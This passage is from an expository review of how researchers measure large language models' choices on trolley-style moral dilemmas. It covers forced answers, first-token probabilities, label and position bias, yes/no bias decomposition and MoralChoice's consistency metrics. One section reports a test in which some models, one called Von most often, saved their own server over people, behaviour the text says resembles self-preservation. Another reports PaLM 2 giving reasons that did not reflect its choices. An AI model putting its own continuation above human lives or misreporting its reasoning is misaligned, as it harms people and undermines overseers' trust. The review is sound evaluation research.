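Of the eleven models with usable scores on the harm statements, ten averaged below 3.31, the mean in a sample of 282 people. GPT-4 averaged 2.04. These models mostly disapproved, in the abstract, of harming some people to help others. But the ratings don't show what any of them would do at the lever, because someone can reject a broad statement about collateral damage and still divert the trolley. A rating scale never requires a choice between the two tracks.

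### Structured fields and second attempts

Researchers can request structured output in the prompt or enforce it while the model generates text. Schelb and colleagues asked for JSON in their prompt, and a model could fail to comply. *Build your own decision model* (Tahir, 2026) explains the stricter method, in which the program masks every token that would break the rules. This in effect sets the probability of those tokens to zero and scales up the rest until they add to one.

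Apply this to the model from the start of the section, and suppose for simplicity that each response is a single token. Pulling has a probability of 0.07, leaving the lever alone 0.03, and everything else 0.90. After masking, the probability of "pull" is

0.07 / (0.07 + 0.03) = 0.70.

The dataset now shows a model that pulls the lever 70% of the time and never refuses. A model that answered every question freely and pulled the lever in 70 of 100 answers would produce the same data. Only the original probabilities could distinguish the two models, and the structured field doesn't record them. If the field accepts free text instead of two fixed values, the model can still refuse within valid JSON, and the researcher must again read and sort the responses.

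Asking again also discards the non-answers, so it gives the same 70%, but more slowly. With a 90% failure rate, getting a choice takes ten attempts on average, and a limit of ten attempts would produce a choice for only 65% of prompts. Samway and colleagues published the share of valid responses after each attempt, so readers can see which models needed more attempts to give a choice. The method depends on some randomness, because at temperature zero a model that has refused once will normally return the same refusal.

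Samway and colleagues define a decision as the first group, the second group or no choice. Their prompt allows only the two groups, so "no choice" never appears in the data. A model can still hedge in the separate reasoning field before it chooses, which a single-letter answer would not record. Models that reasoned before deciding generally saved the larger group more often than models that decided first.

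### Reading the first token

A researcher with access to a model's probabilities can skip the written response. The researcher sends a lettered question, looks up the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the first token of the reply, and takes the higher one as the choice. One request shows how strongly the model leans, which would otherwise take many samples. This method also records a choice when the model would have refused, since "A" and "B" always have some probability, however small.

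Researchers who compare only the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the first token can't tell whether the model was about to refuse or to answer in a full sentence. "I can't choose" and "I would pull the lever", for example, both start with "I". If a refusal would open with "As an AI", the probability falls on "As", which *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) treats as an invalid token.

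Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared models' first-token choices with their full written responses. They put 414 opinion-survey questions to six open models, shuffled the options ten times, and trained a classifier to identify which option each response chose or whether it refused. The first token disagreed with the text up to 66% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 model and as little as 13% of the time for the largest. Refusals accounted for much of the disagreement, with the smallest Llama 2 refusing up to 51% of the time, but many mismatches did not involve a refusal.

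The smallest Llama 2 refused, in its written responses, every question in the "moral scenarios" section of a general knowledge test. A first-token score would still have shown a full set of answers. In another trial, the prompt included a sample question whose answer was C. The largest Llama 2 then put C first about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the prompt told it to start with a letter and gave no sample.

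*Survey Response Generation* (2025) describes two later fixes to the method. One restricts the vocabulary to the answer options, and the other supplies an opening such as "My answer is" and reads the token after it. The second avoids chatty openings, but it also skips the point where a refusal would usually begin. Many providers also return probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, so an unlikely option may have no reported probability.

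First-token readings are sometimes accurate. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) compared them with 100 sampled answers per survey question for one small open model, OLMo, and found the two distributions very close. *Look at the Text* (2024) found a good match for only one of the models it tested, and where the two disagreed, the written answers were more consistent when the researchers altered the questions. OLMo's first-token readings might well be accurate on trolley problems too, but we can't assume the same of other models.

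The same gap can appear when a model writes out its own probabilities. It may write "70% would pull the lever" while its token probabilities give a different figure. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) had models write out how a group of people would divide on a survey question, then measured how often the most likely answer differed from the one given by the models' token probabilities for the same group and question.

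### Models that return only a score

Decision models extend the first-token idea by removing the written reply altogether. TypeSafe AI released Jev, the first model to be called a decision model, in September 2026. Willison (2026) explains in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM* that a user can give it a statement to judge as true or false, a list of options to choose from, or a scale to score something on. Jev returns numbers and no explanation. OpenAI now sells a similar service, the Decisions API, built on its GPT-6 Luna model.

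Such a model can't refuse in words, and its scores hide refusals just as masking does. NOT JEV's *Decision model in your browser*, an independent imitation that runs on a home computer, warns users that its scores cover only the listed options, though the model might prefer another answer.

Landes used 5,240 set-ups to test Jev and the 13 other models. He wrote each dilemma in 24 wordings and described the outcomes in two orders for each wording, which gives 48 versions of each dilemma. An average score above 0.5 counted as a decision to act.

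His most striking results come from a case with the model's own server on the side track and people on the main line. Nobody dies if the trolley hits the server, so this isn't a sacrificial dilemma, and one would expect every model to pull the lever. With 20 people at risk, Jev saved its server in 16 of the 48 versions. GPT-6 Luna and a model called Verdict never did, while one called Von did in 47. Eight of the other 13 models saved the server more often than Jev.

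Landes illustrates the effect of wording with two prompts about five people and the server. Jev scored pulling the lever at 0.69, 0.67 and 0.72 in three runs of one prompt, and at 0.40, 0.41 and 0.36 in three runs of the other. The gap of about 0.3 is far larger than the variation between runs, so the change of prompt reversed the choice. But the second prompt was shorter and put the downside of pulling the lever first. Landes notes that wording and order changed together, so we can't tell from this pair which of them mattered. His full set crosses every wording with both orders, so it could separate the two effects.

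He also cautions that the 48 versions are not 48 independent trials, since each wording appears twice. A bigger problem is that Von doesn't explain its choices. If it gave a reason for keeping its server, a reader might see that it had misread which track the people were on. From the number alone, we can't tell a misreading from something that resembles self-preservation.

### Do forced and open answers agree?

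Röttger and colleagues had two models, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, express opinions on the same 62 statements in longer texts such as blog posts. They used ten wordings for the multiple-choice format and ten for the open one. GPT-3.5 agreed with 19 statements under most of the multiple-choice wordings but disagreed with them under most of the open ones. Mistral did the same with 23 statements. Mistral also always accepted one statement in one format and always rejected it in the other.

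No statement moved the other way, from disagreement to agreement. This looks like acquiescence bias in the multiple-choice answers, though it could equally be that asking for an opinion piece brings out disagreement. Acquiescence bias would matter a great deal in a trolley experiment. If the question is whether to pull the lever, a tendency to agree would raise the rate of utilitarian answers without any change in how the model weighs lives.

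This study's main comparison was between two ways of forcing an answer, though many people cite it as a comparison of forced and unforced opinions. The open-ended prompts told the models to take a clear stance, and the multiple-choice prompts said that the researcher would lose a job if the model didn't choose. The study therefore shows that the format can reverse a forced answer. It is weaker evidence of what the models would have said without being forced, though the unforced responses suggest that most of them would have taken no position.

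Newer studies have more mixed results. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings, forced choices and spontaneous text on 5,144 situations. Of the 17 model configurations with enough usable data, ten kept the same relation between what they endorsed and what they chose across all four sets of situations. A model's ratings predicted its forced choices better than they predicted its free text. When the researchers later offered each model its own earlier answer alongside alternatives they had written, all 17 configurations tended to pick their own. This suggests that a forced choice can match what a model would say freely if that answer is among the options. A trolley prompt with two options usually leaves out the answer a hedging model would have given.

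*Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026) found much closer agreement between response formats. GPT-5.4 played 50 characters in 500 workplace situations and either chose one of three ways to handle its emotions or rated all three. The main links between personality and behaviour were the same in both formats. Both formats were closed, so the study doesn't test free-text answers.

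*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reviews earlier work and finds no agreement on even the direction in which answer format affects results. In one study, choices became more random once the researchers corrected for the order and labels of the options. In another, cultural differences grew stronger when the researchers removed the fixed options, and a third found answers fairly consistent across formats. These studies used different models and subjects, and there may be no general rule.

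### Should researchers force a choice?

The most practical argument for forcing a choice is that it produces comparable data. Nobody could have read free-text answers to 98,440 prompts in 107 languages from 19 models. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) acknowledges that fixed choices lose the richness of an open answer, but uses them because they allow consistent comparison on a large scale. Forced choices also make models easier to compare with people, since the Moral Machine's players had to choose as well.

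Another argument for forced choices is that some systems have to decide. OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) describes software that uses a model to classify an input, route a request or choose the next step. A program that accepts only one of three labels can't use a paragraph on both sides, so a forced choice is a more realistic test of a model in that position than an essay. This supports testing the model in the format it will face, but it doesn't show that forced choices reveal the model's values.

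In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), researchers told models to commit to one recommendation in everyday situations, and a second model transcribed the choice. When the researchers read unrestricted replies by hand, they found that non-committal replies often had an underlying inclination that a user could bring out. They also point out that their instruction involves no trickery and that anyone who wants a clear answer could type it. Even with this instruction, the second model couldn't identify a choice in 4% of the responses.

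Röttger and colleagues hold the opposing view that if a model takes no side by default, the side it picks under pressure is poor evidence of its opinions. One response that Samway and colleagues print shows how a forced choice can look like a preference. The model must decide whether a car saves two criminals or two women. It finds no moral reason to favour either pair, calls the decision essentially random, and says it will take the first group listed. The criminals came first, so the dataset records a choice to save two criminals over two women.

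Researchers who force a choice can detect some ties by listing the groups in both orders. If the model breaks ties by position, its choice will change with the order. But if it breaks them by picking whichever group sounds more vulnerable, the same group wins in both orders and the result looks like a firm preference. Whether it counts as one depends partly on how the term is defined. A weak inclination that appears only when the model is forced to choose is still a fact about the model, and it could matter if someone deploys the model where it has to choose. Reporting it as a view the model expresses when people ask for its opinion would be a mistake.

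The disagreement would be easier to settle if researchers also published unforced responses to the same dilemmas. In the invented example, the few free answers favoured pulling the lever by seven to three. If a forced format also gave about 70%, it would be plausible that the format had revealed an existing leaning. A result of 95% would suggest that the format had produced much of the leaning.

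## What do swapped options and reversed questions reveal?

If a model is choosing between outcomes, the same people should survive when a researcher swaps the options or their labels. Often they don't.

### From "Case 1" to "(A)"

In *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, Takemoto (2024) put self-driving-car dilemmas to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and the smallest Llama 2 chat model. A program generated 50,000 scenarios, though GPT-4 received only 10,000 because of the cost. Each scenario described two outcomes, labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2", and Takemoto asked the models which was better for autonomous driving. He discarded every response that didn't clearly pick a case. That left about 95% of the responses from each GPT model, nearly all of PaLM 2's and 80% of Llama 2's. A larger Llama 2 gave almost no valid answers, so Takemoto left it out.

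Most of the models favoured humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, as people do. PaLM 2, however, leaned slightly towards saving fewer people. When Takemoto asked for its reasons after it had sacrificed the larger group, it often wrote that its choice would lead to fewer deaths, so its stated reasons were not a reliable guide to what drove those choices.

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated the experiment with Llama 2 and got almost identical results. When they kept the scenarios but changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)", Llama 2 either gave an invalid answer or chose "(B)" almost every time, and nearly all its measured preferences reversed.

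A model that always picks the same option should show no preference between kinds of character if each kind appears equally often in both positions. Takemoto's program did not ensure this balance. Oh and Demberg counted 6,256 scenarios in which picking Case 1 favoured the larger group and 2,086 in which it favoured the smaller group. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore seem to favour the larger group, saving it 75% of the time, and to prefer pets to humans and men to women.

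This flaw can explain the "(B)" results, but it probably explains little of what Llama 2 did under the original labels, where 53% of its valid answers were for Case 1. If that split had nothing to do with the content of the scenarios, the flaw would have raised the rate of saving the larger group only from 50% to 51.5%.

Oh and Demberg next generated balanced scenarios and tested more models. One version of OLMo picked Case 2 in 99% of the scenarios. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chose both options and still showed preferences on several attributes, though many of these preferences differed substantially from those Takemoto had reported.

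They also gave four open models 16 versions of the prompt. Some versions changed only punctuation, and one forbade the model to start its response with "I", which blocks "I cannot choose". The table shows how often a model's choice of which group to save differed from its choice under the original prompt. The last column shows how often it chose the same group under all 16 versions.

| Model | New labels, (A) and (B) | "Case 1" and "Case 2" exchanged | Descriptions exchanged | Same choice in all 16 |
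|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53% | 65% | 52% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 10% | 78% | 0.01% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 39% | 43% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20% | 37% | 19% | 12.6% |

The two exchanges in the middle columns help to distinguish a preferred label from a preferred position. If a model always picks "Case 1", both exchanges change which group it chooses, because each attaches that label to the other group. If it always picks the description that comes first, only exchanging the descriptions changes its choice. Mistral's figures of 10% and 78% fit a position bias. Oh and Demberg attribute them to a preferred label, but that should have produced a high figure in both columns.

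The figures in the last column are low partly because 16 versions give a model many chances to change its answer. On average, Llama 3.1 70B switched groups in about 21% of scenarios when the prompt changed. If those switches had fallen at random, it would have made the same choice under all 16 versions in only about 3% of scenarios, but it did so in 12.6%. The switches must therefore cluster in some scenarios, as one would expect if the model has firm preferences in others. It was most consistent about saving more lives and saving humans over pets.

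The smaller models did worse even when the groups differed only in size. Oh and Demberg picked out about 1,000 such scenarios and checked whether three versions of the prompt gave the same choice. Llama 3 8B failed this test 45% of the time on average, but 75% of the time when the researchers exchanged the descriptions. Random guessing would also fail 75% of the time, since that is how often three coin tosses don't all match.

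To rule out confusion, Oh and Demberg wrote scenarios in which one option killed the pedestrians and the other killed nobody. Accuracy stayed high across the prompt versions, so the models could follow the instructions. Oh and Demberg conclude that the models lack the capacity for moral reasoning in dilemmas. But a model with no strong preference between two bad outcomes would also answer consistently in these scenarios and erratically in the dilemmas. Oh and Demberg varied the prompts only for open models, so their results don't show how easily GPT-4 would have changed its answers.

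Some researchers know about these biases but keep the original format. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026) gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet the exact questions that people had answered, to allow a direct comparison, and left checks for position and label bias to a supplementary analysis. But the comparison is fair only if the wording affects people and models in the same way.

### Answering "no" to opposite questions

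A yes-or-no question describes only one option, so instead of swapping options, a researcher can reverse the outcomes of "yes" and "no". *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a badly injured deer that a friend could put down. In one version, the friend waits for your instruction, and you are asked whether you will tell him to do it. In the other, he will do it unless you stop him, and you are asked whether you will stop him. If you answer "no" both times, the deer goes on suffering in the first version and dies in the second. Omission bias is psychologists' term for a preference for doing nothing, whatever the outcome.

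A model biased toward answering "no" would give the same two answers. To distinguish this from a bias toward inaction, researchers need to ask another question in which "yes" means doing nothing, such as "Will you let your friend go ahead?"

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 13 moral dilemmas and nine problems that set self-interest against the common good. A representative sample of 285 Americans answered the same items. In the moral dilemmas, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did, whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule. The models also leaned towards answering "no", even when the question was reworded so that "yes" stood for the course of action that "no" had stood for before. People showed no such lean, although the wording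 affected their answers somewhat.

Both biases reappeared in a second study, with rewritten dilemmas and 474 new participants, and in a third, based on everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. A fourth study compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version trained to be a chatbot had both biases. The version trained only to predict text did not, and neither did Centaur, a version trained further on data from psychology experiments, so further training alone was not enough to cause the biases. In *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), Maier attributed them to the effort to produce what the company and its users considered good chatbot behaviour, but the evidence for this comes from one family of models.

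To test more than 13 dilemmas, Lee and colleagues used the ambiguous scenarios in MoralChoice to build 218 pairs of questions like the deer example. Of eight models, Google's Gemma 3 12B answered "no" to both questions most often, in 55% of pairs, and Gemini 2.0 Flash least often, in 6%. Larger models did this less often than smaller ones from the same family. Llama 3.1's rate, for example, was 49% at 8 billion parameters and 11% at 70 billion.

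Lee and colleagues call this figure the omission bias rate. But "no" always means doing nothing in their pairs, so the rate also includes any bias towards the word "no". They also kept only scenarios on which five simulated philosophers disagreed, which raised the average rate to about 30%, compared with 17% on a random sample of all their valid scenarios. A low rate doesn't always mean that a model is consistent. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered "yes" to both questions in 23% of pairs, which is as contradictory as answering "no" to both. When Lee and colleagues told models to consider moral principles before answering, omission bias fell, but some of the improvement came with a shift towards answering "yes" to both.

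### Separating a stance from a bias

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) is the most thorough attempt to separate these biases. Huang took 20 dilemmas from Cheung and colleagues and rewrote one of them. The subjects include an overloaded lifeboat, a ransom, assisted suicide and the killing of a tyrant. Each dilemma has one option that follows from weighing good and bad consequences and another that follows from a moral rule. Huang tested ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models in 23 configurations, each a model paired with a reasoning setting, and sent 1,353,104 separate requests, mostly in the summer of 2026.

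The basic method is to change a single word. One prompt ends by asking whether the model approves of the cost-benefit course, and its twin asks whether the model opposes it. Both demand a yes or a no. Let *p*₊ be the share of responses that favour the cost-benefit course when "yes" favours it, and *p*₋ the share that favour it when "no" does. Huang combines them into two numbers:

*z* = *p*₊ + *p*₋ − 1

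*b* = *p*₊ − *p*₋

The stance, *z*, runs from −1 (always against the cost-benefit course) to +1 (always for it). The bias, *b*, is positive if the model leans towards "yes" and negative if it leans towards "no". Three invented models illustrate both measures.

| Model | "Yes" to "approve?" | "Yes" to "oppose?" | *p*₊ | *p*₋ | *z* | *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 70% | 30% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0 |
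| Agreeable | 70% | 70% | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Negative | 5% | 5% | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | −0.90 |

The agreeable model answers "yes" 70% of the time when asked whether it approves and 70% of the time when asked whether it opposes. Only the 30% of "no" answers to the second question favour the cost-benefit course, so *p*₋ is 0.30, the stance is zero and the bias is 0.40. A study that asked only "Do you approve?" would report 70% approval for both the consistent and the agreeable model. It would report 5% approval for the negative model and might describe that model as a firm opponent of cost-benefit reasoning, even though its stance is zero.

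### Word, position and verdict

The negative model is close to a real one. With reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of −0.91. The usual instruction, "Answer only with yes or no", puts "no" second, so such a bias could come from the word or from its position. Huang therefore also asked each question with "no or yes". The pull of the word keeps its direction when the order changes, whereas the pull of the position reverses:

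*b*(yes first) = word + position

*b*(no first) = word − position

The word term is the average of the two biases, and the position term is half the difference between them. For Sonnet 4.5, Huang's result is

−0.91 = −0.70 − 0.21.

Most of the bias was a pull towards "no", and the rest was a pull towards whichever word came second. When "no" was printed first, the second pull favoured "yes", giving a total of −0.70 + 0.21 = −0.49. Averaging over both orders would remove the position term but leave the word term of −0.70. The direction of these figures is more reliable than their size, because only 43% of the planned sets of matching questions produced a readable answer to every question.

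Even the word term combines two things, because "no" is both a word and a negative verdict on whatever the question proposes. Changing the print order can't separate them, so Huang replaced the words with letters, such as "A" for yes and "B" for no. Swapping what the letters mean, the order in which they appear, and "approve" with "oppose" gives eight versions. If a model still leans towards the affirmative answer across all eight, neither the letter nor the position can explain the lean, which Huang calls verdict attachment.

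GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model, looked almost unbiased in the ordinary test, where its bias without reasoning was −0.08. In the lettered test, its verdict attachment was +0.42, meaning it gave the affirmative answer about 71% of the time, where a consistent model would average 50%. Its stance was −0.28. Together, these two scores imply that Luna said it approved of the cost-benefit course in 57% of responses and said it opposed the course in 85%. The lean was similar when Huang used the numbers 1 and 2 (+0.38) or plus and minus signs (+0.39). Claude Sonnet 5 also leaned towards the affirmative, by +0.26 without reasoning.

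Verdict attachment depended on how Huang reversed the question. Approving and opposing are not perfect opposites, since a person might do neither or have reasons for both. Huang reran three configurations with a pair of questions that each proposed one of the two courses, much as Cheung and colleagues had done. Luna's verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.13, and Huang could no longer distinguish it from zero. Luna also leaned towards "no", which it had barely done before. Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 said "no" more than before, with Haiku's bias going from −0.74 to −0.94. The +0.42 figure therefore describes how Luna handles "approve" and "oppose" with arbitrary labels, not how agreeable it is in general.

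A "no" to both courses might also be a form of refusal, since a model that may answer only "yes" or "no" can reject both options only by answering "no" to each. Some of Huang's results count against this explanation for the main test. A model that rejected both courses on moral grounds should still reject them when the answers are letters, but the tendency towards "no" fell sharply when arbitrary labels replaced the words. For Sonnet 4.5, the remaining verdict term with the letters A and B was only +0.04, though that figure rests on 11 dilemmas. The explanation is more plausible for the test that proposed each course in turn, where both Claude models did shift towards the negative verdict with plus and minus signs as the answers.

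### Why close calls produce the most bias

Story by story, the bias was largest where the model was nearly undecided. To show this, Huang needed a measure of each model's view that didn't involve "yes" or "no", and so asked how acceptable each course was on numerical scales, using 24 versions of the question. The difference between the two courses gives a score, *θ*, from −1 to +1, with zero meaning a tie. Huang then fitted the curve

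*p*± = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*θ* ± *m*) / *s*)),

where *m* is the push that the question form gives and *s* shows how gradually the answers change as *θ* moves away from a tie. A small *s* means a decisive model.

If *m* = −0.2 and *s* = 0.2, a model at a tie chooses the cost-benefit course in 27% of responses when "yes" means that course and 73% when "no" does, so the bias is −0.46. If the model strongly prefers that course, with *θ* = 0.8, the two shares are 95% and 99% and the bias is only −0.04. The push towards "no" is the same, but it changes few answers when the model has a clear preference.

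A small average bias can therefore mean different things. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning was close to a tie on 17 of the 18 dilemmas in the main analysis, and its answers still barely changed with the choice of word. This is good evidence of robustness, though Huang notes that the margin of error leaves room for some bias. Gemini 3 Flash was close to a tie on only three dilemmas. Its average bias was also near zero, but the fitted curves suggest that the word and the position pushed its answers in opposite directions. It might look much more biased on a set of harder dilemmas.

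The same reasoning applies to Oh and Demberg's results. Models that handled the non-dilemmas well but answered the dilemmas inconsistently may have had the same bias throughout, hidden by the easy cases. The measured bias therefore depends partly on the dilemmas used. The switch case, where most models have a firm answer, should show less bias than a choice between two equally large groups.

Huang tested the model of bias by predicting how Haiku 4.5 would answer ten new dilemmas. The predicted word and position terms averaged −0.44 and −0.37, close to the observed −0.49 and −0.32, partly because errors cancelled. The predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.39. For the position term, assuming the old average would have worked better than using the curve.

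### What reasoning changes

Models don't always reason when asked to, which limits reasoning as a remedy. With reasoning set to low effort, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning tokens in 96.5% of requests, and Sonnet 5 produced none in 99.1%. When Huang allowed Sonnet 4.6 up to 8,000 reasoning tokens, it typically used seven. A researcher who compared "reasoning" with "no reasoning" using these settings would mostly have compared two sets of answers produced with little or no reasoning.

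When models did reason at length, the largest biases shrank. Sonnet 4.5's bias moved towards zero by 0.70, Haiku 4.5's by 0.31 and Claude Opus 5's by 0.28. At maximum effort, Sonnet 4.6 used a median of 656 reasoning tokens and its position term shrank from −0.13 to −0.02, but its bias towards a particular word persisted. Huang collected the maximum-effort data about two weeks after the rest, and the model's behaviour may have changed in between.

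More reasoning sometimes increased bias. GPT-5.4 mini had a bias of +0.01 with no reasoning, +0.19 at low effort and +0.11 at high effort. Luna's ordinary bias hardly changed across the same three settings (−0.08, −0.07 and −0.09), but its verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.32 and then +0.22. Reversing the question alone would not have revealed that fall.

### Letting the model answer in prose

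If the answer code causes the trouble, a researcher can remove it. Huang told the models that they had to decide, asked what they would do, and forbade them to answer with yes, no or a letter. Two other models, from different companies, then read each response and recorded which course the tested model had chosen, or that it had chosen neither.

Huang collected 23,035 of these responses from 21 of the 23 configurations. Both judges found a commitment in 22,471 of them (97.5%). The judges agreed on 99.3% of the responses that both had scored, and all 159 disagreements were about whether the response had committed to a choice, not which choice it made. Changing the order of the options shown to a judge reversed no verdicts in 2,257 comparisons.

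The 97.5% figure shows that a model can choose without a list of options. It doesn't show how often a model would choose without being told to, because the prompt still demanded a decision, as Röttger and colleagues' open-ended prompts had. But the judges could record that a response made no clear choice, which a yes-or-no format would usually have hidden.

The judges were less reliable at telling a hedge from a commitment. Huang read 120 cases, chosen to include many borderline ones, without seeing the judges' verdicts. Huang agreed with one judge about whether a response committed 88% of the time, and with the other 78%. The ambiguity that affected the hand-coded Llama responses remains, though few of these responses were borderline enough for it to matter.

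Across dilemmas, the choices in prose had a correlation of 0.87 with the numerical ratings for the median configuration, and the stance from the paired yes-or-no questions matched the ratings equally well. So yes-or-no questions can still measure a model's view if a researcher asks them in both directions and combines the answers.

An odd result can hold up under all these checks, as one from Gemini 3 Flash did. The model strongly favoured the cost-benefit course in several sacrificial dilemmas where the other models favoured the rule. In one dilemma set in Rwanda, its rating was +0.99, while the other models averaged about −0.67. It gave high numbers when a high number meant "acceptable" and low numbers when the scale was reversed, and it made the same choice in prose, a pattern that a preference for a particular word or position couldn't produce.

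### The limits of twenty dilemmas

Huang's results are less precise than readers may expect from 1.35 million requests. The requests repeat 20 dilemmas in many forms, and the margins of error depend on the 18 dilemmas used in the main analysis. In a simulation, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so about 90% of the time. Huang also didn't correct the main results for the number of comparisons. Of 276 estimated biases, 139 were distinguishable from zero, compared with about 14 expected by chance alone. Under a stricter analysis, 20 of the 23 configurations still had at least one clear bias.

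The stories may also have appeared in the models' training data. Huang changed the form of the question but kept the text of the stories fixed, so a model that passes every test here could still change its answer if someone rewrote the story. Companies can also alter the models they host, so the figures apply to the versions tested on particular dates. One of the two judges came from the same company as several of the models it judged, so it was not fully independent.

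The main analysis excludes the other two dilemmas, both about a vet, because of refusals. Huang's software flagged refusals in 4.3% of requests across the whole study, mostly on these two dilemmas. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was an exception. Nearly all its flagged responses discussed the dilemma but declined to answer a moral question on a numerical scale. Sonnet 4.6 refused at least 471 of 480 rating questions about the vet with reasoning off or on low effort, but none with a budget of 8,000 reasoning tokens, very few of which it used.

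## What does asking the same question many times measure?

Asking a model the same question many times shows how likely it is to give each answer to that exact prompt. If it says "pull" in 70 of 100 responses, the chance that it says so is probably near 70%. That figure might be 30% with a different wording, or with the same wording two months later. The MoralChoice survey combines repeated sampling with changes of wording, which helps to distinguish an undecided model from one whose answer depends on the form of the question.

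### From responses to a likelihood

Scherrer and colleagues use six forms of each question, made from three styles with the two actions in both orders. One style asks the model to answer A or B, another asks it to repeat the action it would take, and the third asks it to say yes or no to whether it prefers one action over the other. The model answers each form ten times, or five if the scenario is clear, with no memory of its earlier answers.

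A program then matches each response to an action. It looks for the exact wording of an allowed answer, then for common variations, and finally for words with the same stem. The action likelihood is the share of valid responses that choose action *a* under form *z*:

*p*(*a* | *z*) = (responses choosing *a* under *z*) / (valid responses under *z*)

The average over the six forms is the marginal action likelihood:

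*p̄*(*a*) = (1/6) Σ_z *p*(*a* | *z*)

Scherrer and colleagues chose to give every form of the question the same weight, and they acknowledge that other weights could lead to other conclusions. Nobody knows how often real users would phrase the question each way.

Entropy measures how evenly the answers are divided:

*H*(*p*) = −Σ_a *p*(*a*) log₂ *p*(*a*)

With two actions, it is 0 bits if the model always chooses the same one and 1 bit if it chooses each half the time. Scherrer and colleagues calculate the entropy of the averaged likelihood, and also the entropy under each form separately, which they then average. Their remaining measure, question-form consistency, captures how far the individual forms stray from the average:

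*C* = 1 − (1/6) Σ_z Σ_a *p*(*a* | *z*) log₂ [*p*(*a* | *z*) / *p̄*(*a*)]

If all six forms give the same likelihoods, every logarithm is zero and *C* is 1.

The paper doesn't state the base of its logarithms, but it equates an entropy of 0.7 with a split of about 80 to 20, which is right only for base 2. The base matters when comparing studies, because *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) uses natural logarithms, which would give an 80–20 split an entropy of 0.50 and a 50–50 split an entropy of 0.69.

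### Two models that both score 50%

As a simplified example, two hypothetical models answer the same question in two forms. The first chooses at random between action 1 and action 2 under both forms. The second always picks action 1 under one form and action 2 under the other. Averaged over the two forms, each model has a 50% likelihood of choosing action 1, so the entropy of the average is 1 bit for both.

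The coin-flipper's entropy is also 1 bit under each form. Its likelihoods never differ from the average, so its consistency is 1. The form-follower always gives the same answer to a given form, so its entropy is 0 under each form. Its likelihood for the chosen action is 1, and the average is 0.5. This gives log₂(1 / 0.5) = 1 for each form, so its consistency is 1 − 1 = 0.

The average hides the difference because it adds two kinds of variation together. When the forms have equal weight,

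entropy of the average = average entropy per form + (1 − *C*).

That is 1 + 0 for the coin-flipper and 0 + 1 for the form-follower. Someone who asked the form-follower the question 1,000 times in one form would conclude it had a firm view.

Refusals can produce the same scores, because MoralChoice leaves them out when calculating the likelihood and counts a question form with no valid answers as 50–50. The table shows the effect on two models that refuse, assuming ten responses per form.

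| Invented model | Average for action 1 | Entropy of average (bits) | Average entropy per form (bits) | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-flipper | 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Form-follower | 50% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses every time | 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Refuses nine times per form, then picks action 1 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Entropy and consistency can't distinguish a model that never answers from one that chooses at random, and they can make a model that refuses 90% of the time look completely certain if its remaining answers agree. Distinguishing these models requires a separate refusal rate, which Scherrer and colleagues report.

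Small samples also distort these scores. A real coin-flipper would lean one way by chance in most sets of ten answers. With ten answers to each of six forms, its expected scores would be about 0.92 for entropy per form and 0.94 for consistency. With five answers per form, they would fall to 0.83 and 0.86.

Scherrer and colleagues call a model consistent if *C* is above 0.6, which is a lenient standard. A model that chose action 1 in 85% of responses under three forms and in 15% under the other three would score 0.61 and pass.

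### What MoralChoice found

In the clear scenarios, most of the 28 models usually chose the common-sense action, but only GPT-4 and Claude Instant 1.1 always did. GPT-4's result is less impressive because GPT-4 wrote those scenarios, under instructions to make the right choice obvious, though human annotators then checked them. Mistakes shared by many models often involved sport or games, such as faking a foul in basketball or taking a shortcut in a marathon.

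Six of the smallest models were much less certain than the rest, and the two measures show different reasons for this. Three OpenAI models resembled the form-follower, giving firm answers that changed with the order of the options or the style of the question. One Google model and two from the BigScience project were closer to the coin-flipper. An average likelihood would not have distinguished these two groups.

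In the ambiguous scenarios, most models had no clear preference. Seven did, with an average entropy of about 0.7. A model could average 0.7 by splitting 80–20 in every scenario, or by giving the same answer every time in 30% of scenarios and splitting evenly in the other 70%.

Four of the seven agreed closely with one another: GPT-4, PaLM 2, Claude v1.3 and Claude Instant 1.1. Every pair had a correlation of at least 0.75 across the scenarios. For example, all four strongly preferred to use deadly force against the escaping prisoners and not to help the dying mother end her life. Scherrer and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences produced this agreement. The open models they used for comparison lacked this training but were also much smaller, so the comparison can't show whether training or size explains the agreement.

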